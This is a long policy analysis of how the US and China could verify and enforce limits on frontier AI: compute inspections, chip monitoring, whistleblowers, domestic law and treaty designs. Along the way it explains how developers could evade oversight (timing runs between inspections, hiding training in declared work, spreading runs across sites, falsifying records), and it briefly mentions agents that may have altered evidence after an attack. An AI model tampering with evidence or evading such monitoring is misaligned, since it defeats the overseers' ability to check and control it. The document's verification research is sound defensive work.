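Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres almost immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart propose that they count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Visits show what hardware a company has but not what it is computing, and a 29-day run could begin and end between visits. If inspectors came at one random moment in each 90-day period, they would have only a 32% chance of being present during a run that fell within that period. If the company knew the date in advance, it could schedule the run to avoid the visit.

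It is much easier to confirm that chips are switched off than to check what they are computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off AI hardware whenever the available methods could not show that it was doing only permitted work. Inspectors or approved devices would confirm that it stayed off. This would need little new technology, but it would be expensive because the switched-off chips could otherwise be serving paying customers.

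Checking chips while they work requires monitoring devices, either built into the chips or attached nearby. Built-in features could make a chip run only approved software and sign a record of the code and data behind each result. Baker and colleagues think this would give inspectors the clearest view, but they doubt that today's chips could withstand tampering by a determined government. Intel reported that 55 weaknesses were found in 2024 in its own security technologies of this kind and those of its competitor AMD. A flaw that no software update could repair could require replacing the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

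In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about security features that some chips already have, though they agree that adding new ones would take years. They also note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither China nor the United States could be sure that the other's chips contained no hidden functions. Some designs would also block forbidden work, which would let whoever controlled the permissions shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

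Separate devices avoid part of this problem because they can be simple enough for both sides to examine. One kind would copy a sample of the data moving between chips, and another would measure power use or temperature. Inspectors would compare the readings with what the declared work should produce. Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and install some devices in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test a tamper-resistant processor that engineers could attach to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because several technical problems remain unsolved and precise monitoring might require a device for each of millions of chips.

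Researchers were still testing the components in 2026. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use and other work, including training hidden within declared ordinary use. The test covered a realistic kind of cheating but only one chip, whereas a real data centre would have thousands. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a group of chips. This would give inspectors raw evidence of what declared chips did, but it does not address undeclared ones.

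Even fairly precise measurements could miss a large violation. Suppose a country declares a million H100s and inspectors can account for 95% of their working time. The remaining 5% equals the work of 50,000 chips, enough to complete the 10²⁶ run in 58 days. Inspectors would therefore need greater precision as total computing grew, even if nobody became better at cheating.

Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run. Running the declared code on the declared data from one saved snapshot should produce the next. If a developer divided a run into 1,000 segments and secretly used forbidden data in 20 of them, inspectors who repeated 100 random segments would have an 88% chance of choosing at least one of the 20. Repeating 100 segments would take a tenth of the original computing, or 10,000 H100s for 29 days. Repeating only ten would reduce the chance to about 18%. Researchers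 also need a way to prevent a developer from inventing a false record that passes the test, which Baker and colleagues still list as an open problem.

### Insiders and intelligence agencies

A large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 76%. With only 20 people, it would be about 10%. The 0.5% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a government would keep a secret project small and choose loyal staff. Both will become easier as AI takes over more of the work.

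Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin sooner than most technical methods. Baker and colleagues propose anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular meetings between employees and inspectors. If inspectors interviewed everyone in private, an employer would find it harder to tell who had revealed something. Both countries would also have to protect employees from prosecution, since a Chinese engineer who gave information to Americans could otherwise be charged with spying.

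Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission. They might find an undeclared order for cooling equipment, intercept a message or recruit someone who works at a data centre. But a government that accuses its rival may have to expose its source or ask others to believe the accusation without seeing the evidence. Hacking a data centre to check compliance could also look like an attempt to steal a model.

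An ambiguous finding need not end the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely, and only later demanding a temporary shutdown or imposing penalties. They also note that a government that promptly reports a violation by one of its own companies gives some evidence that it was not involved. Governments could send such reports through the incident channel.

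### Proving a claim without handing over the model

Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but a company that gave them full access could lose a model worth billions of dollars. Governments have similar worries about military secrets. Harack and colleagues describe methods that would let a company prove a claim about its model without revealing the model.

Suppose an American company had to show Chinese inspectors that a new model had passed the replication test. A device in its data centre would first calculate a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If anyone later changed even one of those numbers, the fingerprint would no longer match. The inspectors would receive the fingerprint but could not reconstruct the model from it.

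The company would then load an encrypted copy into a neutral data centre that both governments had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the fingerprint matched and run the inspectors' tests without showing the model to the inspectors or the questions to the company. Only the results would leave the data centre. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each contains eight trillion bits, whereas 1,000 pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits. The inspectors could therefore learn something about the model's abilities but could not reconstruct the model from the results.

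Each side would have to trust the building for different reasons. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the company's side controls what information leaves, if necessary by blocking radio signals and searching staff. The inspectors' side supplies and protects the computers so that it can trust the results. AISI has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot is encouraging, but no participant had the resources or motives of a rival government trying to break the system.

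The same fingerprint could show that a company was running the model it had tested. Inspectors would also need a fingerprint of the safeguards, because a company could test a model with its filters on and then switch them off for selected users. Inspectors could try a public product themselves, but they would learn nothing that way about a model the company used only internally.

Such records would also have been useful after the Hugging Face attack, when METR could not fully rule out that agents had altered the evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says data centres that routinely keep verifiable records could use them to support claims about particular incidents during training or testing. A government trying to show a rival that nobody had ordered an attack could then offer better evidence than a company's word.

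If inspectors publish every detail of their tests, a developer can train its model to pass, but the developer needs some details to be sure that the tests are fair and do not extract secrets. Harack and colleagues propose making the equipment and procedures open to examination while keeping at least some test questions secret.

### What inspectors would still miss

A developer could spread a training run over several smaller sites. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that some newer methods require so little communication between sites that each can appear to be doing work unrelated to AI. If the 11,000 chips in the example were divided among 20 sites, each site would draw less than 1 MW. A chip register would still help, since the total number of chips stays the same. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting how quickly small groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. The groups could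 still be used to answer users' questions, but training a large model across them would be inefficient.

Checks on large training runs also do nothing about copies of models already released. *Beyond Training* concludes that governments would have to rely on controlling the hardware instead. Such controls could limit mass use, but they would hardly affect someone who needed only a few chips.

Computing is also harder to monitor when a company owns its chips than when it rents them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses how cloud companies could watch for forbidden activity, as banks do, but notes that a company using its own chips has no such intermediary. A remote military data centre would be even less open to outsiders. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment so that later inspections are easier to accept.

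Some of the most important changes to AI systems leave no physical trace. A few engineers can remove a safeguard, give a model better tools or find a more efficient way to train it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might check compliance with limits on research. Inspectors could monitor the computing power researchers still need to test their ideas, and the small number of people able to advance frontier AI. Both kinds of monitoring would become less effective if AI systems did more of the research and needed less computing power for it.

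### Which red lines governments could check

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They judged the ability to verify rules on AI weapons to be very limited at the time, and expected it to remain limited after the same effort. The table applies these estimates, and the evidence on each method, to the limits proposed so far.

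| Rule | Now | After some years of work |
|---|---|---|
| A named data centre stays switched off | Yes, with inspectors on site | Yes, with fewer visits |
| No open-weight release without an agreed test | Partly: anyone can see the release, but not whether the test was honest | Probably |
| No training run above 10²⁶ operations | Partly: large sites are visible, but their work is not | Probably at declared sites; less certain for hidden or scattered chips |
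| A replication test before a model goes online | No, unless the developer gives outsiders deep access | Probably for declared models, if the test itself is good enough |
| No AI-led research into better AI without human approval | No | Perhaps never with much confidence |
| No autonomous weapons above an agreed limit | Hardly | Perhaps never: a software update could change what a weapon may do |
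| No machine-started attack on nuclear command systems | No | Perhaps never: an intrusion may not show who or what ordered it |

The methods governments can use now may lose much of their value before better ones are ready. If efficiency triples each year, satellites could become unable to detect the example run after 25 months, while reliable monitoring of computation may take five years to be ready. Research funding has been small for a problem of this size. Baker and colleagues list grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for monitoring built into hardware more generally.

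A first agreement could still combine several imperfect checks. If a chip register, a whistleblower programme and intelligence agencies each had an independent 10% chance of exposing a secret run in time, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27%, just above the 25% that was enough to deter cheating in the small-danger game. The chance would be lower if the same deception could defeat more than one check.

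The two governments should begin with the register, because it becomes harder to compile with every chip sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if all new chips went to monitored sites, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

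## The domestic rules an agreement would rest on

To keep a promise that no company in its country will train a model above a threshold, each government needs the legal power to find out what its companies are building, to test it and to stop it. A president can keep a promise not to launch a missile by giving no order, but limiting AI training means controlling what companies do in their own buildings. These companies include OpenAI and Google in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

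Voluntary compliance is a poor substitute for domestic rules. Suppose five companies could build a model above the threshold, and each is 95% likely to honour a voluntary request to halt. If they decide independently, the chance that all five comply is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. These numbers are invented. Real companies would also watch one another, so if one carried on, the others would find it harder to hold back.

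### What binds American companies

Trump signed his main order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. This part of the order cannot be used to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

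The classified test would be awkward in an agreement with China, because Beijing cannot accept a threshold it isn't allowed to see. Even Americans had trouble learning how the arrangement worked. In September, advocates were still asking Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would find it easier to compare methods with foreign scientists. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, says CAISI has skilled staff who have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models for security risks. CAISI has also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. But it depends on such agreements for access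 to models, and the June order does not mention CAISI. Commerce is only one of the departments that the NSA and its partners must consult.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets no common testing method and names no government-appointed auditor. The auditors report to each company's own board, so the government might never see what they find.

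The general duties that bind frontier developers come from state laws. California and New York require safety plans and incident reports, though New York's law takes effect in January. Illinois requires safety audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as part of a wave of state laws. In October California added a process for validating auditors.

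The Trump administration has opposed binding state rules on AI without putting binding federal ones in their place. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that two months later the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate, calling a bill that required safety plans and incident reports "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

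| American measure | Does it bind companies? | What it lets officials see or test | Could Washington use it to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | No | Models that developers choose to submit | No |
| White House Accord | No | Nothing directly; auditors report to company boards | No |
| State laws | Yes | Safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | No; the states enforce them |
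| Export-control letter | Yes | Nothing | Partly; it covers access by foreigners |
| FRONTIER Act | Not yet law | Incident reports, audits and safety assessments | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |

### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

Ten days after Trump ruled out licensing under his order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners on its own staff in the United States.

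Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. It announced this the same day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government can therefore take a model away from its users within hours, but a company that could check its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans.

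Lutnick's letter relied on a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that risk reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors doubt it already has that power.

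An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order went beyond what the law allows. Commerce then let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 on 26 June, and on 30 June it told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). If the government was still restricting Mythos 5 in July, as MacCarthy and Schonander wrote, it must have had other grounds. The courts may now never decide whether the letter was lawful.

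The order lasted 18 days. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington acts fast when alarmed but can reverse itself just as fast, on grounds it never published. Anthropic wanted something more predictable. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

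### The bills before Congress

Congress has not passed such a statute, but it is more likely to try in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold the House by at least 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. They will still need Republican votes in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, and Trump can veto what they pass. In Shenzhen he said of AI that "we have to watch it", but VOA also quotes him as opposing anything "to control or stifle" it.

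The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving the federal government a general power to stop a model. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's law. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an "emergency order" suspending a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill began with a sponsor from each party, but the Democrat, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet accepted the changes. Her version would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

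Even this bill would be a poor fit for an agreement with China. A model that had just passed an agreed threshold might pose no imminent danger, because thresholds are meant to prompt early action. A company told to halt could argue in court that the secretary had not shown that a catastrophe was near. Congress would need to also let the secretary suspend a model for exceeding a limit the United States had agreed on with another country.

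Two other proposals would be a poor basis for an agreement because one does too little and the other too much. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a system had caused a catastrophic incident. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a new safety agency. That would stop American companies whatever China did, so Beijing would have no need to offer anything in return.

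### What China regulates

Since 2021 China has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI. The most important, from 2023, covers generative AI, or models that produce content such as text and images. According to Sheehan, before a company offers such a model to the public, it must register the model with the government and ask it thousands of questions on subjects such as "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination. At least 90% of the answers must be "correct". The company must also screen its training data in a similar way.

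This gives Chinese officials far more power to see and test models than their American counterparts have, but it mainly serves to control information. A chatbot could answer every political question as the Party wishes and still help someone attack a power grid. A 90% pass mark would also be far too low for catastrophic risks. If a model refused to help design a pathogen nine times out of ten, a terrorist could get help by repeating the request.

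Later rules go further by requiring companies to label AI-generated content and by strictly regulating companion chatbots, which the government regards as a psychological risk to users. The rules on agents are the most relevant to loss of control, but in July Sheehan still called those safeguards "emerging". China's AI Safety Governance Framework also covers loss of control, but it is only guidance. China's compulsory rules therefore mostly address speech and social harm, while its work on catastrophic risk remains largely voluntary.

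China's voluntary rules include commitments that 17 companies, among them DeepSeek, signed through an industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams, much as American companies had done under Biden. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, represents the country in international discussions of AI safety. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so it can bring scientific expertise to those discussions, but it has no authority over companies. American officials would still need to find a contact who does. US Trade Representative Greer complained in September that most governments have no dedicated AI department to contact, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

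China could probably add tests for hacking or self-replication more easily than the United States could make any test compulsory. Chinese companies already register their models, and the regulations often leave details to technical standards that officials can revise. Sheehan adds that Chinese regulators had a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, and have learned a great deal from years of setting tests and reading the results. But they would need different experts for pathogens and cyberattacks.

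### If the presidents agreed on a halt tomorrow

If Trump and Xi agreed to halt further training, internal company use and release to customers of every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, they would have very different domestic tools for enforcing the agreement.

| What has to stop | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Release of new models | A request to each company; letters could block foreign access the same day | Regulators withhold registration, which takes effect at once for public services in China |
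| Services already running | The same letters, with the same gap for American users | Regulators suspend the service, probably within days |
| Training and internal use | No clear power; a new law would take months at best | The 2023 rules don't apply; officials would use broader security laws or instructions from the Party |

Trump would start by telephoning the companies. That might work for a while. Mayer Brown reports that on the day Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. But companies that halt together without a legal order risk antitrust suits. Plaintiffs have already filed such suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring.

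If a company refused, Commerce could send it a letter like the one to Anthropic. The letter would probably disrupt training too, since foreign researchers could no longer work on the model. A company with enough American staff could continue, though, and could also challenge the letter in court. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to order developers to report large training runs, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The reports would have helped to identify the models above the threshold, but would not have stopped anyone from training one.

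China's regulators could act on public services almost immediately. The 2023 rules let them suspend a service when the violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi's shares began trading in New York, the CAC, the internet regulator, barred it from signing up new customers. Two days later the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The ban on new customers lasted until January 2023.

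The 2023 rules cover only models offered to the public in China, so they leave out training and internal use. Xi could close that gap with other laws or a private instruction, and few Chinese executives would challenge him in court. A halt ordered by Xi would therefore be quicker and more complete than one ordered by Trump, but harder for outsiders to confirm. When Commerce stopped Fable 5, lawyers published its legal grounds and a customer sued, so Beijing could follow the dispute from public documents. Washington might never learn that Alibaba had received a private instruction, or that officials had quietly withdrawn it.

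The two governments need different laws because the United States lacks a clear power to stop training, while China mostly lacks a published rule that states the threshold, covers unreleased models and sets penalties for companies that break it. Either government could pass its law before an agreement and have it take effect only when the other country's does. The first to do so would give the other firmer evidence of its intentions than a speech, without slowing its own companies.

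### Does regulation lose the race?

Opponents of American rules usually cite competition with China. House Speaker Johnson has warned that hurried legislation would let China win the AI race, and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there must be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", according to CBS News. Cruz assumes that China would build them even if the United States did not. The argument about competition has already weakened one rule. Trump cancelled an earlier version of his June order hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger the lead over China. Sheehan reports that the earlier version gave the government 90 days with a model instead of the final 30.

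David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued more specifically that dozens of conflicting state laws would slow companies down. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Jon Bateman replied that few of the laws overreach and that most govern familiar matters such as discrimination in hiring. An economist at the trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the total rests on the group's own assumptions, so it does little to settle the question. About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. That part estimates how many businesses would use AI, which is little evidence of who would build the best model.

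Sheehan offers China as a counterexample, concluding that its 2023 rules "didn't dramatically slow down innovation". When the rules took effect, China's best models were far behind. The rules made some companies wait months for permission to release a model, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Yet over the next year and a half, China's leading companies largely caught up.

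Sheehan's example refutes the strongest version of Johnson's claim, that a country with heavy rules cannot compete. It is much weaker evidence that rules don't slow companies down, because Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without them. Followers can also copy, which makes catching up easier than leading. Sheehan denies that regulation caused the recovery and gives more weight to researchers, capital and computing power. He uses the same factors to explain why American companies have since regained some of their advantage.

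The Chinese rules also delayed release more than research. A company waiting for permission could keep training its next model, so a wait of several months need not have set its research back by that long. Companies could also keep training during Trump's 30 days. Even if that period held up all of a company's work, it would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of an American lead of six to twelve months, and in practice much less. The Chinese experience is therefore fairly reassuring about testing and registration.

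It does not show what a halt on training would do, because such a halt is meant to slow companies down. Johnson's objection is strong against a halt that only the United States observes, but much weaker if China verifiably stops too.

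## Forms an agreement could take

Specialists have proposed agreements ranging from meetings at which neither country promises anything to far more demanding measures, such as a halt that both observe. The proposals below are ordered from least to most demanding, followed by a plan to deter dangerous projects without an agreement.

### Sharing methods without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander want each government to show the other how it tests for and reduces a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could badly damage critical infrastructure. They would keep export controls, limits on open models, and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Neither side would be obliged to do anything because of what it learned.

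Sheehan, who calls his version "AI safety in parallel", would refuse to bargain. He argues that the safety of advanced AI is a problem that keeps changing, and that a government working on it only to earn looser chip controls would do so half-heartedly. If Chinese officials wanted only looser controls, he would walk away. He expects both sides to learn something, since Americans have more experience testing frontier models and Chinese regulators have more experience running a compulsory testing system. He also thinks officials who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume there are none.

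This arrangement needs only engineers who know the tests and officials allowed to discuss them, not inspectors or new laws. But it does not change the incentive to race. In the small-danger game, both governments would still race even if they knew everything about each other's tests. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and says the governments would then have to adapt quickly. They could not adapt very quickly, because the monitoring equipment and laws for a stronger agreement take years to prepare. His better answer is that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably unachievable for now, so refusing the modest exchange would not produce a treaty.

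### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, also treats the September agreements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power. Such measures suit two governments that want AI's military advantages but worry about how a nuclear-armed rival will use it. China warned of "strategic miscalculation" in a 2021 position paper on military AI.

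Governments could agree to much more than a hotline. The staged plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, includes advance notice of training runs and releases above an agreed size. Once a year, each government would also tell the other in confidence what its most consequential systems can do, what hardware they use and where its data centres are, but would not hand over the models themselves.

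Such measures reduce misunderstanding, but an AI system that nobody can stop is dangerous even when everyone understands what is happening. Notices could also make the race worse if they showed who was ahead, so they should give only a training run's start date and the fact that it exceeds the agreed size.

Lonergan claims only that these measures could reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation. A more ambitious agreement may not be possible at present. McGuire, who favours negotiated limits, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

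### Limits on particular uses and capabilities

In a negotiation over limits, each side would give something up in exchange for the other doing the same. McGuire wants mutual constraints like these. Triolo's red lines would also cover the theft of models and their use by non-state actors. The MIRI plan includes a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems.

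These limits require very different things of governments. Two governments that promise to keep powerful models from terrorists mainly have to police their own companies and criminals. If they promise not to build AI with a certain capability, they need an agreed test, access to each other's laboratories and the legal power to stop a company.

MacCarthy and Schonander object that the two sides lack the minimum trust that red lines require. They also fear trades such as giving China better chips in return for restrictions on its open models. They don't accept the 2024 nuclear statement as a counterexample, because neither side gave anything up for it.

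Trust matters less where the two governments want the same thing or can check what the other is doing. Non-state actors are therefore a good subject to start with, and Bessent named them in both May and September. Model theft is a poor starting point because Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, so Beijing would probably see a red line against it as a rule against China alone. McGuire's proposal has a similar problem, since its "modest" constraints for the United States suggest that China would have to accept more.

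### A coordinated slowdown

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in 2026. They warned that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say how to set the pace. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

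*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, turned the idea into five goals for the September talks. By early December, the governments had clearly agreed to only one.

| What the think tank wanted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent warnings | The governments agreed to set up the incident channel, but neither has announced that it works |
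| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down | They have published none |
| A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | They have a dialogue on risks and benefits, but pacing is not a stated subject |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | They have made none |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | Xi spoke about human control, but the governments issued separate texts |

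An agreement to slow AI development also needs a measure of speed. The obvious candidate is the size of training runs, though *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that limiting it would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. Suppose that training becomes three times as efficient each year and that companies also quadruple the computing they use. Their effective computing would then grow 12-fold each year. If governments froze the size of training runs, it would only triple each year, and companies would need about two years and three months to make the gain they would otherwise make in one. On these assumptions, a freeze would slow progress by roughly half. The fourfold growth is an invented figure, however, and AI systems that speed up research could shorten the delay.

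On 8 September, Bessent rejected the idea of a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The Center for American Progress replies that Bessent's reason depends on what China would do, so American officials should ask. They could begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. The center argues that Beijing would have selfish reasons to listen, because a rogue system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It also thinks Chinese leaders probably fear a rushed American model more than any of their own. These are guesses about Beijing, but Washington would lose very little by asking.

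If China agreed, the United States would still need to verify its compliance, and Beijing has similar doubts about Washington. A post from China's state broadcaster, which many observers read as Beijing's terms for the September talks, demanded that the United States first prove its rules work on its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits from January 2028. That seems generous, because Beijing could fairly answer that neither the investigations nor the law would slow an American company down today.

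The proposal on publishing research has the advantage of not depending on China's response. If American laboratories published better ways to control AI and Chinese developers used them, Americans would be safer even if China published nothing. The laboratories would still have to weigh safety against capability, as Sheehan advises.

### A treaty that waits for danger signs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would pause a model's development only if public testing institutes judged its risk unacceptable. Member governments would have to make sure the developer complied. Training compute would determine which models the institutes examined. The institutes would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private firms audited the developer's security and management.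 Inspectors would trace chips, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used.

Companies already make promises of this kind voluntarily, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them "if-then commitments". A treaty would make these commitments binding and let someone other than the company decide when the condition was met.

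An article in the South China Morning Post argues that a conditional treaty solves problems of both timing and coordination. Some experts expect human-level AI within two or three years, while sceptics think it could take a decade. Both groups could support the treaty because it would restrict little until a serious threat was close. It could appeal to Chinese officials if they think the danger is remote, since they would expect to give up very little, although they would still have to admit inspectors from the beginning.

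Testing is the weak point. Scholefield and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they cite AISI's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The MIRI team goes further, arguing that governments must halt development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists they would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

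The governments would have to set the trigger for a halt well below the dangerous level. Suppose a dangerous skill doubles every four months and testers examine each developer's newest model every three months. A developer's newest model could be just below the trigger at one test and 68% above it at the next. To be sure of catching the skill before it reached the dangerous level, the governments would have to set the trigger at no more than about 60% of that level. If they needed another three months to agree on a halt and enforce it, the trigger would have to be at about 35%. Some models that weren't dangerous would then set it off, and their developers would object strongly.

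Scholefield and colleagues suggest that the institutes could require a safety case in addition to tests, in which the developer must present evidence that the risks are below a set level. This would help when the tests were inconclusive, because the developer would need that evidence before continuing. The safety case would still fail if both the developer and the institutes overlooked the danger.

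### A treaty against superintelligence

The MIRI team doesn't trust anyone to recognize the danger in time, so its draft would halt progress toward superintelligence now, possibly for decades, until the danger had passed. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have covered it. People could keep using existing models.

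Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. This threshold follows from the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, whereas 100 would need 117 days. But if training efficiency tripled every year, after two years 16 chips could train an equally capable model in 81 days.

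The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Progress can also come suddenly. The MIRI team cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. The team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, which would make a ban easier to check.

A country that broke the rules, or one outside the treaty that tried to build superintelligence, would usually face sanctions first. It could then face sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice but would have to give up or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips.

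*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, had earlier also proposed a worldwide moratorium. It set a threshold of 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of MIRI's, and called for a review in Geneva at least once a year.

The MIRI team admits that its plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt companies and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. These are terrible terms if the danger is small. The team replies that no government would accept even a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology. This argument is strong for someone who accepts the 10% figure, but many experts do not. In a 2023 survey the team cites, only 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

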